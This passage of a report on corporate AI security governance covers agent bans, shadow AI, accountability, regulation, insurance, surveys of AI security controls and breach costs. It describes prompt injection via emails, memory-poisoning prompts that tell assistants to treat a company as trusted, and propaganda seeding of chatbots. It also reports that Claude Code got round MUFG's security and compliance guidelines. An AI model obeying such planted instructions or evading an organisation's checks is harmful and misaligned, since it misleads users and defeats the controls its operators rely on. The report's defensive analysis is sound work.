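In October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, set out a rule that outside AI agents may not operate customers' accounts, although some can read data such as balances through approved connections, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them," Dimon told analysts, as quoted in Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The bank uses agents internally and plans to offer its own to customers, so the rule depends on who controls the agent.

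Other companies started banning specific agents in February 2026. OpenClaw, a free agent that controls a computer's mouse and keyboard, became popular before security teams had examined it. Financial News (2026) reported that the Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had restricted it, with Kakao keeping it off its internal network and work devices. A Meta executive told staff they could lose their jobs for running it on their usual work laptops, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*.

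The Japanese bank MUFG built its own version of Claude Code because the original was too good at finding information and getting round the bank's security and compliance guidelines, according to *MUFG builds compliance-ready Claude Code*.

These companies lifted their bans for reasons other than proof that the risk was gone. Samsung cited competition. Contract terms had improved, but OpenAI had already said, a week before Samsung's 2023 memo, that it would exclude business subscribers' conversations from training by default. That would have removed much of the danger, though Samsung would still have had to trust OpenAI's servers.

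### Whether bans increase shadow AI

In IT Brew's *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway*, Mark St. John, a co-founder of the browser-security company Neon Cyber, argues against bans on the grounds that employees keep using AI and hide it. The company then has no logs of that use and no say over contract terms, and its data may go to a free service that trains on it. Samsung's experience fits this argument. OODA Loop cites a survey by the security company ExtraHop in which many companies with restrictions said that employees tended to use the restricted tools anyway.

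Walmart's approach is a common alternative. The company first blocked generative AI, then built its own assistant and allowed outside tools as long as staff didn't enter company information. It monitors the use of outside chatbots on company devices and steers employees towards safer tools without treating them as offenders, according to Mezha.Media's *Після двох років з релізу ChatGPT, більшість компаній досі не мають правил* (2024).

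The argument that bans cause shadow AI is stronger than the evidence for it. In May 2026, Neon Cyber surveyed 227 American office workers who use AI at work, and 48.3% admitted knowingly breaking an AI policy. But 63% said their company had a clear policy, and 49.3% would use a tool before the company approved it, so hidden use also happens where companies allow AI. The survey left out anyone who obeyed a ban by not using AI. Neon Cyber also sells software for monitoring workers' AI use. A better test would compare similar companies with and without bans, or one company before and after a ban.

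Whether a ban on chatbots helps depends on how many people ignore it and how much riskier hidden use is than approved use. Suppose 100 employees want to use a chatbot, a personal account is four times as risky as an approved one, and ten employees would keep using personal accounts even if the company offered a good tool. Offering the tool then results in 90 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 130 units of risk. A ban results in 4 units for each person who ignores it, so it is safer only if fewer than 33 of the 100 do. If personal accounts are ten times as risky, a ban is safer only if fewer than 19 ignore it.

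Nobody knows the real numbers, and the sum leaves out the work that staff lose under a ban. Still, it suggests treating chatbots and agents differently. An employee can use a chatbot on a phone, where the company cannot block it. An agent such as OpenClaw is useful at work mainly if it runs on a work computer or signs in to work accounts, and the company controls both. A ban on unapproved agents is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on chatbots, and it may prevent more harm.

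A slow approval process can have much the same effect as a ban, so the insurer promises an answer within ten working days, and each refusal should name a similar approved tool.

### Who is accountable

Companies differ on who owns these rules. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable for AI governance and risk. The most common answer was the technology function (29%), followed by a dedicated AI leader or team (26%) and the security chief (17%).

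A survey by Zeltser and Sounil Yu found that the security chief or central security leadership was primarily accountable more often, though still at fewer than half of organisations. The question covered only decisions about securing AI, and the respondents were all security professionals. A company could fit both results if its technology chief owned the AI policy and its security chief owned the controls.

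In Zeltser and Yu's survey, one in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable. Respondents in the undecided group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose security chief was accountable. The undecided group is small, and choosing an owner may not itself lead to controls, since a company that takes AI security seriously probably does both.

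Each candidate to own the AI rules has a drawback. The technology chief usually wants the rollout to succeed. The security chief understands the attacks but does not run the departments that use AI, such as claims, and a new AI team may lack the authority to stop a project. Deloitte argues that no single function can manage all the risks, but that sharing them should not make it unclear who is accountable.

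At Samsung, each affiliate's chief executive oversees how the business uses AI, and a dedicated team handles data governance and model management, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung bets on AI to reinvent how it works*. The insurer could make its technology chief the owner of the policy, so that employees who want a new tool have one person to ask, and give the security chief the right to veto a tool. The head of claims would still accept the risks of the claims assistant, as in the review.

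### Laws, contracts and insurance

Some of the rules companies follow are set by outsiders. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must cover data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause model errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention prompt injection by name, but an injected instruction is an input that changes a system's outputs.

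The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name. Companies that use a high-risk system have lighter duties, including following the provider's instructions and keeping the logs they control for at least six months. The Act classes AI that prices life and health insurance as high-risk. A home insurer's claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, but the insurer could still use Article 15 as a checklist.

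These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should confirm with their lawyers which dates are in force before planning around them.

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, covers AI vendors as it covers other technology suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers and secure audit and exit rights for important services. They must also report a major incident within four hours of classing it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. New York's financial regulator told firms in October 2024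 to include AI in the risk assessments that its cybersecurity rules already required.

British and EU data-protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data to the regulator. If a prompt injection causes the insurer's assistant to send out files, the insurer needs to know whose files they were. Without a log of retrieved passages, it may have to treat every customer as affected.

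Contract terms can force a company to change its AI policy quickly. JPMorgan removed Claude from the approved models for its Hong Kong staff because of the wording of Anthropic's licence terms, according to a Financial Times report summarised in NDTV's *After Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase Cuts Anthropic Access For Hong Kong Staff*. Goldman Sachs had done the same in April. The approved list therefore needs to record where staff may use each tool, and any work that depends on a model needs a backup model. Agents are also subject to the terms of the websites they use. Amazon forbids unauthorised agents on its site, so an insurer's agent that looked up the price of a damaged television there could put the insurer in breach of Amazon's terms.

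Customers can add their own conditions. A property company with 500 insured buildings might require its insurer to name every AI vendor that receives its data, or forbid the insurer to train models on its claims. The insurer has to build these conditions into the claims assistant's settings, because claims handlers cannot remember each customer's terms.

Insurance may not cover these losses. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Cyber policies are separate, and their wording varies. Coalition, a cyber insurer, added wording in 2024 to confirm that its policies cover certain security failures involving AI.

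Without such wording, the claim could depend on how the policy defines its terms. A policy may cover only unauthorised access, but an injected assistant uses access that the company gave it. Cover for fraudulent payments may require that the fraudster deceived an employee, and it could be unclear whether that includes a handler who released the money after reading a false summary. The insurer should ask its own cyber insurer about both cases before it buys the policy and get the answers in writing. It should also check its answers on the application form against its logs and permissions, because it could lose the cover if it wrongly states that a person approves every payment.

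## How many companies have the controls, compared with how many deploy

Survey estimates of how many companies have security controls for AI vary widely. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government survey, 24% of the businesses that use or are considering AI had practices to manage its security risks. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations assessed the security of their AI tools. In the *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) from Check Point, which sells network security, 14% had AI policies that they enforced and audited. These results can all be right, because the pollsters asked different companies different questions.

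The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has the most reliable figures. The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses for it, mostly by phone, and weighted the answers to match the real mix of sizes, sectors and regions. The sample includes very small firms, which most security surveys leave out. The results are less reliable for large companies, because only 155 of the businesses had 250 or more staff.

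The World Economic Forum and PwC are better sources on large companies but poor sources on typical ones. Zeltser and Yu had only about 300 respondents, who chose to take part, but they published their questions and data, so anyone can check the results.

Vendor figures come last because alarming results help vendors sell. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses scans of its customers' cloud systems, so it shows what those companies run rather than what they say in a survey. But it covers only companies that bought the scanner. Check Point's figures come from a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals, according to TechInformed.

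| Source | Who or what it covers | When | What it asked or measured | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | 2,112 UK businesses, random sample | August to December 2025 | Whether the business has practices to manage the security risks of AI | UK government; Ipsos ran it |
| World Economic Forum | Business and security leaders in several regions | Published January 2026 | Whether the organisation assesses the security of AI tools before deploying them | The Forum, with the consultancy Accenture |
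| PwC | 3,934 leaders in 71 countries, 36% of them at companies with revenue of $5 billion or more | May to July 2026 | Which threats the organisation is least prepared for | PwC, which sells security services |
| Zeltser and Yu | Over 300 security professionals | July to September 2026 | Which parts of their AI systems have a dedicated control | The two authors |
| Orca Security | Live cloud systems of more than 1,200 customers | April to June 2026 | Settings, software versions and stored keys | Orca, which sells the scanner |
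| Check Point | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Early 2026 | Policies, tests and controls on AI systems | Check Point; Cybersecurity Insiders ran it |

### How many companies use AI

Ipsos asked businesses to choose the statement that best described their use of AI tools, including ChatGPT, at any level and for any task. In late 2025, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it, a total of 31%. Another 45% said AI was not relevant to them. Adoption was higher among medium-sized (39%) and large businesses (45%).

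DSIT asked about AI for the first time in this edition, so its results cannot show a trend, but other official statistics show AI use rising. The Office for National Statistics found that 9% of British businesses used AI in September 2023 and 23% two years later. In the EU, where Eurostat counts companies with at least ten employees, the share rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The US Census Bureau's figure rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% in autumn 2025. The Bureau then widened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%. All of these figures are at least a year old, and use has almost certainly grown since.

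Vendors report much higher use. In Check Point's survey, 70% of organisations had generative AI in live use, and only 6% did not use it at all. Check Point surveyed security and IT professionals, so it could only reach companies that employ them. Ipsos asked for the person most responsible for cyber security, and that person had an IT job in only 3% of businesses with fewer than ten staff. Check Point's method would therefore miss nearly all businesses of that size, which make up 81% of UK employers.

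The 70% also covers very different levels of use. Of all respondents, 35% described their production use as limited, 25% described it as broad, and 10% said generative AI was core to the business.

How companies use AI matters more for security than how many use it. An employee who asks ChatGPT to improve an advert counts as AI use in DSIT's survey, but gives an attacker little chance to poison data or inject a prompt. Systems like the insurer's assistant carry most of the risks in this report. Orca Security found that 51.5% of its customers were building their own AI applications. Of those, 64% had a vector database, the usual sign of a RAG system, and 56% had installed software for building agents. Having that software installed does not mean that an agent has access to anything important. Orca counted 786 agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, at 8% of organisations.

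### The best estimate of controls in ordinary businesses

Ipsos asked only the 31% whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place to manage the risks" of AI. Of these businesses, 24% said yes, 31% said no and had no plans to introduce any, and 38% said no but might do so. DSIT's main report describes this last group as planning to act, but the answer Ipsos offered, printed in DSIT's technical report, was only "we may implement these in the next 12 months". We therefore can't add the 38% to the 24% and conclude that most of these businesses have controls by now.

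The share of all UK businesses that were interested in AI and had such practices is:

0.31 × 0.24 = 0.074, or about 7%

That is roughly 105,000 of the country's 1.4 million employers. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 6% and 9%.

The 24% understates the share of AI users that had practices, because businesses only considering AI had little reason to write rules for it yet. But even if every business with practices had already adopted AI, practices would cover only 7.4 of the 21 percentage points of adopters, or about 35%. So roughly two-thirds or more of the businesses using AI in late 2025 reported no specific practice for securing it.

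Some of them may not have needed many controls. One small business told interviewers that its only AI was a website chatbot so restricted that using it was "like talking to our website". A five-person firm that drafts adverts with a chatbot might need only a rule against pasting in customer details. General security controls also give AI systems some protection, and 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights to particular users.

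DSIT gives the 24% only for businesses as a whole. It does split several related answers by size.

| Business size | Has adopted AI tools | Has reviewed its immediate suppliers' cyber risks | Has reviewed its wider supply chain | Has a formal cyber security policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 staff) | – | 12% | 5% | 31% |
| Small (10 to 49) | – | 22% | 10% | 52% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 39% | 30% | 13% | 75% |
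| Large (250 or more) | 45% | 48% | 24% | 89% |
| All businesses | 21% | 15% | 6% | 36% |

The supplier figures matter because most companies buy their AI from other companies. A review of immediate suppliers might have led a company to ask what Salesloft could do with the keys to its customer database, but only a review of the wider supply chain would reveal that a vendor's product contains LiteLLM. Even among large businesses, fewer than half had reviewed their immediate suppliers and a quarter had reviewed the wider chain.

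The question covered suppliers of every kind, so a company that answered yes may review its payroll provider but not its AI vendors. The share of large businesses reviewing their immediate suppliers has also changed little in recent years, apart from a spike in 2022/2023, even though AI vendors were appearing throughout that time.

The share of large businesses that require suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year, though Ipsos put this question to only half of the sample. These certificates include Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates. A vendor can meet all five requirements and still sell an AI assistant that is vulnerable to prompt injection, for example through instructions in a stranger's email.

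### Why 24% and 64% can both be right

The main reason for the difference is company size. DSIT calls a business with 250 staff large, whereas the World Economic Forum calls an employer with 1,000 or fewer small and also reports results for employers with more than 100,000. Micro and small businesses make up 97% of UK employers, so they largely determine any average that counts each business once.

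Suppose that 20% of micro businesses interested in AI have security practices for it, along with 35% of small businesses and 60% of medium and large ones. If the AI group had the same mix of sizes as all employers, the average would be:

0.81 × 20% + 0.16 × 35% + 0.03 × 60% ≈ 24%

These three rates are invented, but they show that most large companies could have practices in place while the national figure stayed at 24%. Supplier reviews follow the same pattern in the table above, where 48% of large businesses carry them out, compared with 15% of all businesses.

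The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the gap, because DSIT's question was easier to answer yes to and still produced the lower figure. A company that assesses AI tools before deployment, which is what the Forum asked about, could reasonably tell Ipsos that it had a practice for managing AI risks.

The 24% figure is more useful to a minister who wants to know how many businesses need help, while the 64% is more useful to a bank comparing itself with other banks, because its peers are more like the Forum's respondents. The 24% also counts every business equally, so a corner shop has the same weight as an insurer that holds a million customer files. That makes it a poor guide to how much of the nation's data is behind good controls.

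### Whether controls are improving

The World Economic Forum reports that the share of organisations assessing their AI tools rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. The Forum takes this to mean that more organisations are setting up structured ways to manage AI securely. In the 2026 edition, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them only once, and about a third had no process.

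Part of the rise may come from the way the Forum asked the question. A manager whose company once looked over a chatbot might not claim to have "a process" but would choose "one-time assessment" from a list. If the 2025 survey offered only yes or no, some companies like the 24% that chose "one-time assessment" would have answered no. In the extreme case, all of them would have done so, and the only fair comparison is between 37% and the 40% with periodic reviews, which is almost no change. Part of the rise is probably real, though, since new AI rules and a year of supply-chain attacks gave companies good reasons to start checking.

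A one-time assessment goes out of date as soon as the vendor releases a new model or somebody adds a tool, so the 24% that assessed only once still need to reassess after such changes.

Half of the security leaders PwC surveyed named attacks on AI systems as one of their biggest gaps in preparedness. Cloud threats came next at 40%, followed by break-ins at third parties at 34% and ransomware at 33%. Security and risk leaders also put data poisoning (52%) among the AI-enabled attacks they were least prepared for.

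These answers are compatible with the progress the Forum reports. A company may have learned how exposed it is by starting to assess its AI tools. Or it may have better controls but have deployed so many new agents that it is less prepared than before. PwC's figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures how leaders feel rather than what they have installed.

This result also cannot show a trend by itself. If PwC reworded the list of threats, or added one about AI, the votes could have moved even if nobody's defences had changed. The result is comparable with the previous edition's only if both questionnaires offered the same choices. PwC does compare years on the protection of data, which AI systems depend on. In the survey, 5% of companies had fully implemented all seven data measures, down from 7% a year earlier, and the average company had implemented three.

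Surveys of senior leaders, such as PwC's and the Forum's, may also make controls look better than they are. The security company Heimdal surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and America. According to its paid press release on TechRound, 29% of American executives thought their company had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who managed that risk. In Britain the figures were 18% and 11%. Heimdal sells security software, so its survey may overstate worry overall, but its commercial interest is less likely to explain the gap between executives and staff.

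### From a written policy to a working control

A company can truthfully tell the World Economic Forum that it assesses AI tools before deployment even if it has no defence against prompt injection or poisoning. Suppose the insurer's process were to have vendors fill in a form about where they store data, whether they train on customers' prompts and whether they have an audit certificate. Those questions are sensible, but the answers would not have revealed the flaw that the testers found in the insurer's own letter tool.

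A company can also find a problem when it assesses software and adopt the software anyway. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer told DSIT that the company's new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication, an extra login check that most security guidance recommends. The interviewee had raised this during setup, but "it still didn't stop us adopting it". The company could have answered yes if asked whether it assessed its software.

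Check Point's survey is the best source on how far companies have turned their policies into controls, because it asked the same people many questions. The more directly a measure would stop an attack, the smaller the share of respondents who reported having it.

| Answer in Check Point's survey | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Changed their security strategy because of AI | 77% |
| Run generative AI in production | 70% |
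| Have documented AI security policies | 45% |
| Have broadly deployed controls that check inputs, outputs and tool use as the model runs | 17% |
| Enforce and audit their AI policies | 14% |
| Can block malicious prompts in real time | 13% |
| Always scan AI models before deployment | 7% |

At most a fifth of the companies that run generative AI in production enforce and audit their policies (14 ÷ 70). The survey also found that 56% either had no formal security testing for their generative AI applications or tested them only occasionally, so many of the companies that believe their controls work can't know whether they do.

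Some of the numbers are low because the wording is strict. The 14% excludes companies that enforce their policy but do not audit it. The 7% covers only companies that always scan their models, so it excludes one that scans nine out of ten, though Check Point's commentary drops the word "always" and says that only 7% scan models. Companies that rent a model through a vendor's service have no model file to scan. The report's overview says that 64% of organisations have deployed agents in live systems, but the detailed finding is that they have agents "in pilot or production", and a pilot may have no access to anything live. Check Point recommends a single security architecture across the whole network, which is the kind of product it sells.

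The 13% figure for respondents who can block malicious prompts may be too high. Nasr and colleagues showed that filters that catch familiar attacks often fail once the attacker adapts, so a respondent could honestly answer yes and still be exposed. A company with no filter would count as a failure even if its agent could not reach anything valuable. If the insurer switched off its vendor's filter but kept its limits on payments, its score would fall though its risk would barely change.

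Other vendor surveys found similar results to Check Point's on written policies. OpenText's *New Survey Findings* reports a Ponemon Institute poll of nearly 1,900 IT and security practitioners, in which more than half of enterprises had deployed generative AI and 41% had data privacy policies specific to AI. OpenText sells identity management and data protection software. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said that their AI could act on its own. The 87% in the title shows widespread dissatisfaction but not how many companies lack a control, because a company with good controls may also want better ones.

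In November 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) reported that nearly half of Canadian office workers had received no guidance from their employer on using AI safely. Some of those employers may have a written policy that their staff don't know about, and would report having one if surveyed.

### What scans of cloud systems found

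Scans avoid the problem of optimistic answers, but their results depend on what the scanner counts. Orca Security found that 99.9% of alerts about AI software flaws with an available fix (104,284 of 104,390) remained unpatched.

That is hard to believe as a measure of how companies behave. In DSIT's survey, 73% of large businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Many probably break their own rule, but they are unlikely to ignore 999 fixes in every 1,000. Orca may remove an alert from its records when a customer updates the software, in which case almost every remaining alert would be open, however quickly customers work. Orca describes the 104,390 as alerts that "could be closed today", which fits this explanation. It would be more useful to know how many days customers take to install a fix after its release, or what share of the flaws found in January are still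 there in June.

The alerts also cover more than generative AI. Orca's list of AI packages includes numpy and scikit-learn, which programmers have long used for ordinary statistics, and Pillow, which handles images. A medium-severity numpy flaw from 2021 still affects 46.9% of the customers that use AI. Running software with a five-year-old flaw is poor maintenance, but the danger depends on whether the company's program uses the faulty part and whether an outsider can send anything to it.

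Other results in the report are more reliable. Orca found that 81% of organisations with AI packages had at least one with a known flaw, up from 62% in its 2024 report. About half of the alerts concerned flaws with a published working attack, compared with 0.2% two years earlier.

Stored keys show a mixed trend.

| Finding in Orca's scans | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI users with a key in an insecure place | 20% | 28.4% |
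| Anthropic users with a key in an insecure place | 13% | 40% |
| Hugging Face users with a key in an insecure place | 35% | 24.9% |
| SageMaker users with administrator access left on | 98% | 75.8% |

SageMaker is Amazon's service for building and training models. Keys have become less safe where use is growing fastest, while two older problems have eased. Orca's comparison is better evidence of a lag than the 99.9%, because it covers the same measures over two years. But Orca's customers may have changed in that time, and companies that recently adopted Anthropic's models may be less experienced than those that started in 2024. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March searched computers for such keys.

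Orca also reports that 57% of organisations using Bedrock had not configured its guardrails, which are Amazon's filters for prompts and replies. Elsewhere the report describes this as 57% running agents without guardrails, but the scan counted everyone who uses Bedrock, and many of them only send a model questions. A check of the Bedrock settings would also miss filters from other vendors. Since filters are the weaker kind of defence, it would be more useful to know how many of the 786 agents had permissions they did not need.

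### Which parts of an AI system have the fewest controls

Zeltser and Yu asked which parts of an AI system had their own dedicated control. The parts least likely to have one were the software that connects a model to its tools and data, the data flowing through an agent as it runs, and the credentials the agent acts with. At the insurer, these are the program that turns the model's text into a draft payment, the emails and policy pages in the prompt, and the assistant's account on the payment system.

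The same survey found that companies mostly secure AI with general-purpose tools they already have. Features built into AI and cloud products came second, then controls that companies built themselves, and products made for AI security came last. Companies can still be protected without those products. The insurer's best protection, for example, is the rule of paying only accounts already on file. That would probably count as an ordinary finance control, so the insurer might appear in the survey with no dedicated control for its agent.

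General security tools miss some attacks on agents, though. Software that detects stolen accounts looks for logins from a strange country or at a strange hour, but an assistant that obeys a malicious instruction in an email uses its own account, from its usual server, in working hours.

AI-generated code was the most widespread AI asset in the survey, but fewer than half of the organisations that had it reported a dedicated control, and almost nobody named it as a main worry. Programmers' existing checks may well be enough for code that passes through them. But staff outside engineering now write small programs with AI, and Zeltser warns that this code often bypasses the usual checks. If a claims handler asked a chatbot for a script to sort invoices, the script might install packages that had not been scanned, including any whose names the model had invented.

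For most of the controls that earlier sections recommended, these sources offer only a distant substitute.

| Threat | Closest available figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training or fine-tuning data | 52% of security and risk leaders put data poisoning among the AI-enabled attacks they are least prepared for (PwC) | How many companies can trace each training record to its author |
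| Planted documents | 64% of customers using AI have a vector database (Orca Security) | How many limit who can add documents to it |
| Prompt injection | 13% can block malicious prompts (Check Point) | How many limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds |
| Altered models and packages | 7% always scan models (Check Point) | How many fix versions with hashes, or wait before installing updates |
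| Compromised vendors | 15% review immediate suppliers (DSIT); 46% have no structured assessment of AI vendors (Check Point) | How many restrict the keys their vendors hold |

The figures cover policies, filters and scans because those are easy to ask about or detect. Permissions are harder to measure, since a pollster would have to ask about each agent separately and the respondent might not know the answer. DSIT could still ask in its annual survey whether any AI system can send messages or move money without a person's approval, and whether outsiders can write text that the same system reads. A business that answers yes to both is exposed to prompt injection whatever its policy contains.

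## Why controls lag and whether the lag causes losses

Most British businesses that used AI in late 2025 had no specific practice for securing it. The usual explanations are pressure on managers to approve AI, missing skills, vendors that switch AI features on by default, unfinished standards, and too much trust in existing security tools. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others, and much of it comes from surveys by companies that sell security products.

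### Pressure to approve AI

In Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers said they had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called those concerns "extreme" but overridden. TrendAI, the Trend Micro unit that sells AI security to businesses, published the findings. It commissioned the polling company Sapio Research to run the survey, according to Trend Micro's *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026).

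The 67% figure doesn't show that pressure led companies to leave out controls. It would include a manager who felt pressured but insisted on narrow permissions for an agent before approving it. Managers may also have felt similar pressure over cloud services ten years ago, and the published results include no comparison.

Another survey suggests that security staff often succeed in holding back AI agents, at least for a while. In AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 86% of organisations had delayed deploying agents because of data security and data management problems, by nearly six months on average, and 37.9% had cancelled an agent rollout. AvePoint sells data-governance software. Its numbers are also hard to reconcile, because only 29.3% mentioned a delay when describing how they had responded to the risks of agents.

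A company can face both security delays and pressure for quick returns. In the same survey, 86.3% wanted a return on their AI spending within 12 months. A project that loses six of those months to a security delay has little time left to build controls. The pressure is probably real, but nobody seems to have measured how many controls companies leave out because of it.

### Skills, defaults, standards and existing tools

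In AvePoint's survey, 65.9% of respondents were highly or extremely concerned about a lack of skilled staff for AI agents. This is weak evidence that a skills shortage explains the lag in controls, because it was the lowest of eight concerns that all scored between 65.9% and 76%.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an interview study of 28 organisations, is useful because it predates the chatbot boom. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Skills may therefore be lacking partly because organisations chose not to pay for them.

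The explanation about vendors' default settings has the least evidence. In AvePoint's survey, the share of organisations that did not know whether staff were using unapproved generative AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. But employees can choose those tools themselves, so the rise doesn't show that vendors turned them on by default. The 2020 interviews point to a related problem, that companies assume the vendor has dealt with security. One respondent bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust models.

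Unfinished standards do hinder companies. There is no settled test for prompt injection, for example. In Trend Micro's survey, 41% named unclear regulation or compliance standards as a barrier. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the most cost-effective work still to do, placing playbooks for responding to AI incidents third and concrete technical standards seventh.

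However, missing standards can't explain why companies skip old controls such as access control, which has had standards for decades. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on their AI models and data, and that fewer than half were actively securing the accounts that software and agents use. The companies that skipped these controls had failed to apply existing security tools to AI, rather than relied on them too heavily.

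Existing tools fall short against some attacks. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that an attacker can plant a false memory through an ordinary web page or email, which may leave no malware or stolen password for those tools to find.

Workload also makes controls lag, and the evidence for this is better than for most of the other causes. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a blog post by jcmunera (2026), summarises the annual Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecoms company Verizon. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers already exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix. Security teams that are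 falling behind on ordinary updates will probably fall behind on securing AI too.

### A comparison with multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication, the extra login check, would be a good benchmark for how long a new control takes to spread, but the comparison would need the share of companies using it each year since it became available. Verizon's figures are only a snapshot. According to jcmunera, 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Fixing half of the problems with weak passwords and wrong permissions took almost eight months.

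Multi-factor authentication is a mature control that most cloud services already include, so neither draft standards nor missing tools can explain that result. The result suggests that AI controls could lag for years after NIST finishes its documents, but it doesn't show whether the lag for AI is longer or shorter than the lag for multi-factor authentication.

### What the breach studies count

IBM (2026) sponsored a Ponemon Institute study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. The law firm Alston & Bird puts the exact figure at 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. These are shares of breached companies, so the share among all companies must be lower.

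IBM's headline finding is that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", at an average cost of $6 million. The term means that the attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people with deepfakes or to write malware, not that they attacked a company's AI system. Better controls on the insurer's claims assistant would not stop a deepfaked phone call to its finance team.

A third figure needs similar care. Joos (2026) reports that incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average and others $4.70 million. The overall average was $4.99 million, which works out only if about 46% of breaches were in the AI group:

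(4.99 − 4.70) ÷ (5.33 − 4.70) ≈ 0.46

That is more than twice the 21% with an attack on an AI system, so the AI group must include other cases, perhaps involving unapproved AI tools, which Cybersecurity Dive (2026) says played a part in 43% of incidents.

IBM puts the average cost of a prompt injection breach at $5.89 million. Model inversion, in which an attacker works out sensitive training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million. IBM's summary doesn't give the number of cases for either. Only about 126 of the 602 companies (21%) had any attack on an AI system, and prompt injection can account for only some of those, so a few very expensive breaches could have pushed up the average.

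The most common causes of these attacks were familiar ones: compromised plug-ins, applications and connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%).

Verizon's dataset is much larger, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% began with a software flaw. Stolen credentials accounted for 13%, according to jcmunera. Outside vendors or suppliers were involved in 48%, up from 30% a year earlier, and the Drift theft was one of these cases. Neither poisoning nor prompt injection appears among the leading entry points.

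Verizon's announcement also says that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. But the report itself, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), gives 45% as the share of employees who regularly use AI, "authorized or not". It adds that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts. If that applies to the regular users, about 30% of employees (0.45 × 0.67) regularly use AI outside company accounts. Source code is the material they upload most often, which leaks company data without any action by an attacker.

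### Confirmed poisoning attacks

Nobody seems to have publicly documented an attacker causing a measurable loss by poisoning a named company's training data or document library. CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026) reports very few confirmed public examples of large-scale poisoning attacks on companies. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that most known examples were demonstrations.

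The nearest thing to a count of poisoning attacks comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey in which two practitioners (1.4% of respondents) described one at work. Nobody checked their accounts, and the survey predates most companies' use of LLMs. Another participant described what looked like poisoning but turned out to be a badly configured filter.

Attempts are better documented than losses. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional claims in an assistant's memory. All 31 were ordinary businesses, including a security vendor. Clicking a company's "Summarize with AI" button opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already typed in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did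 not show that any user lost money, and it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian propaganda websites and accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat its claims. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing its sites. The campaign was aimed at the public, but a company that rents one of those models could see the same claims in the model's answers.

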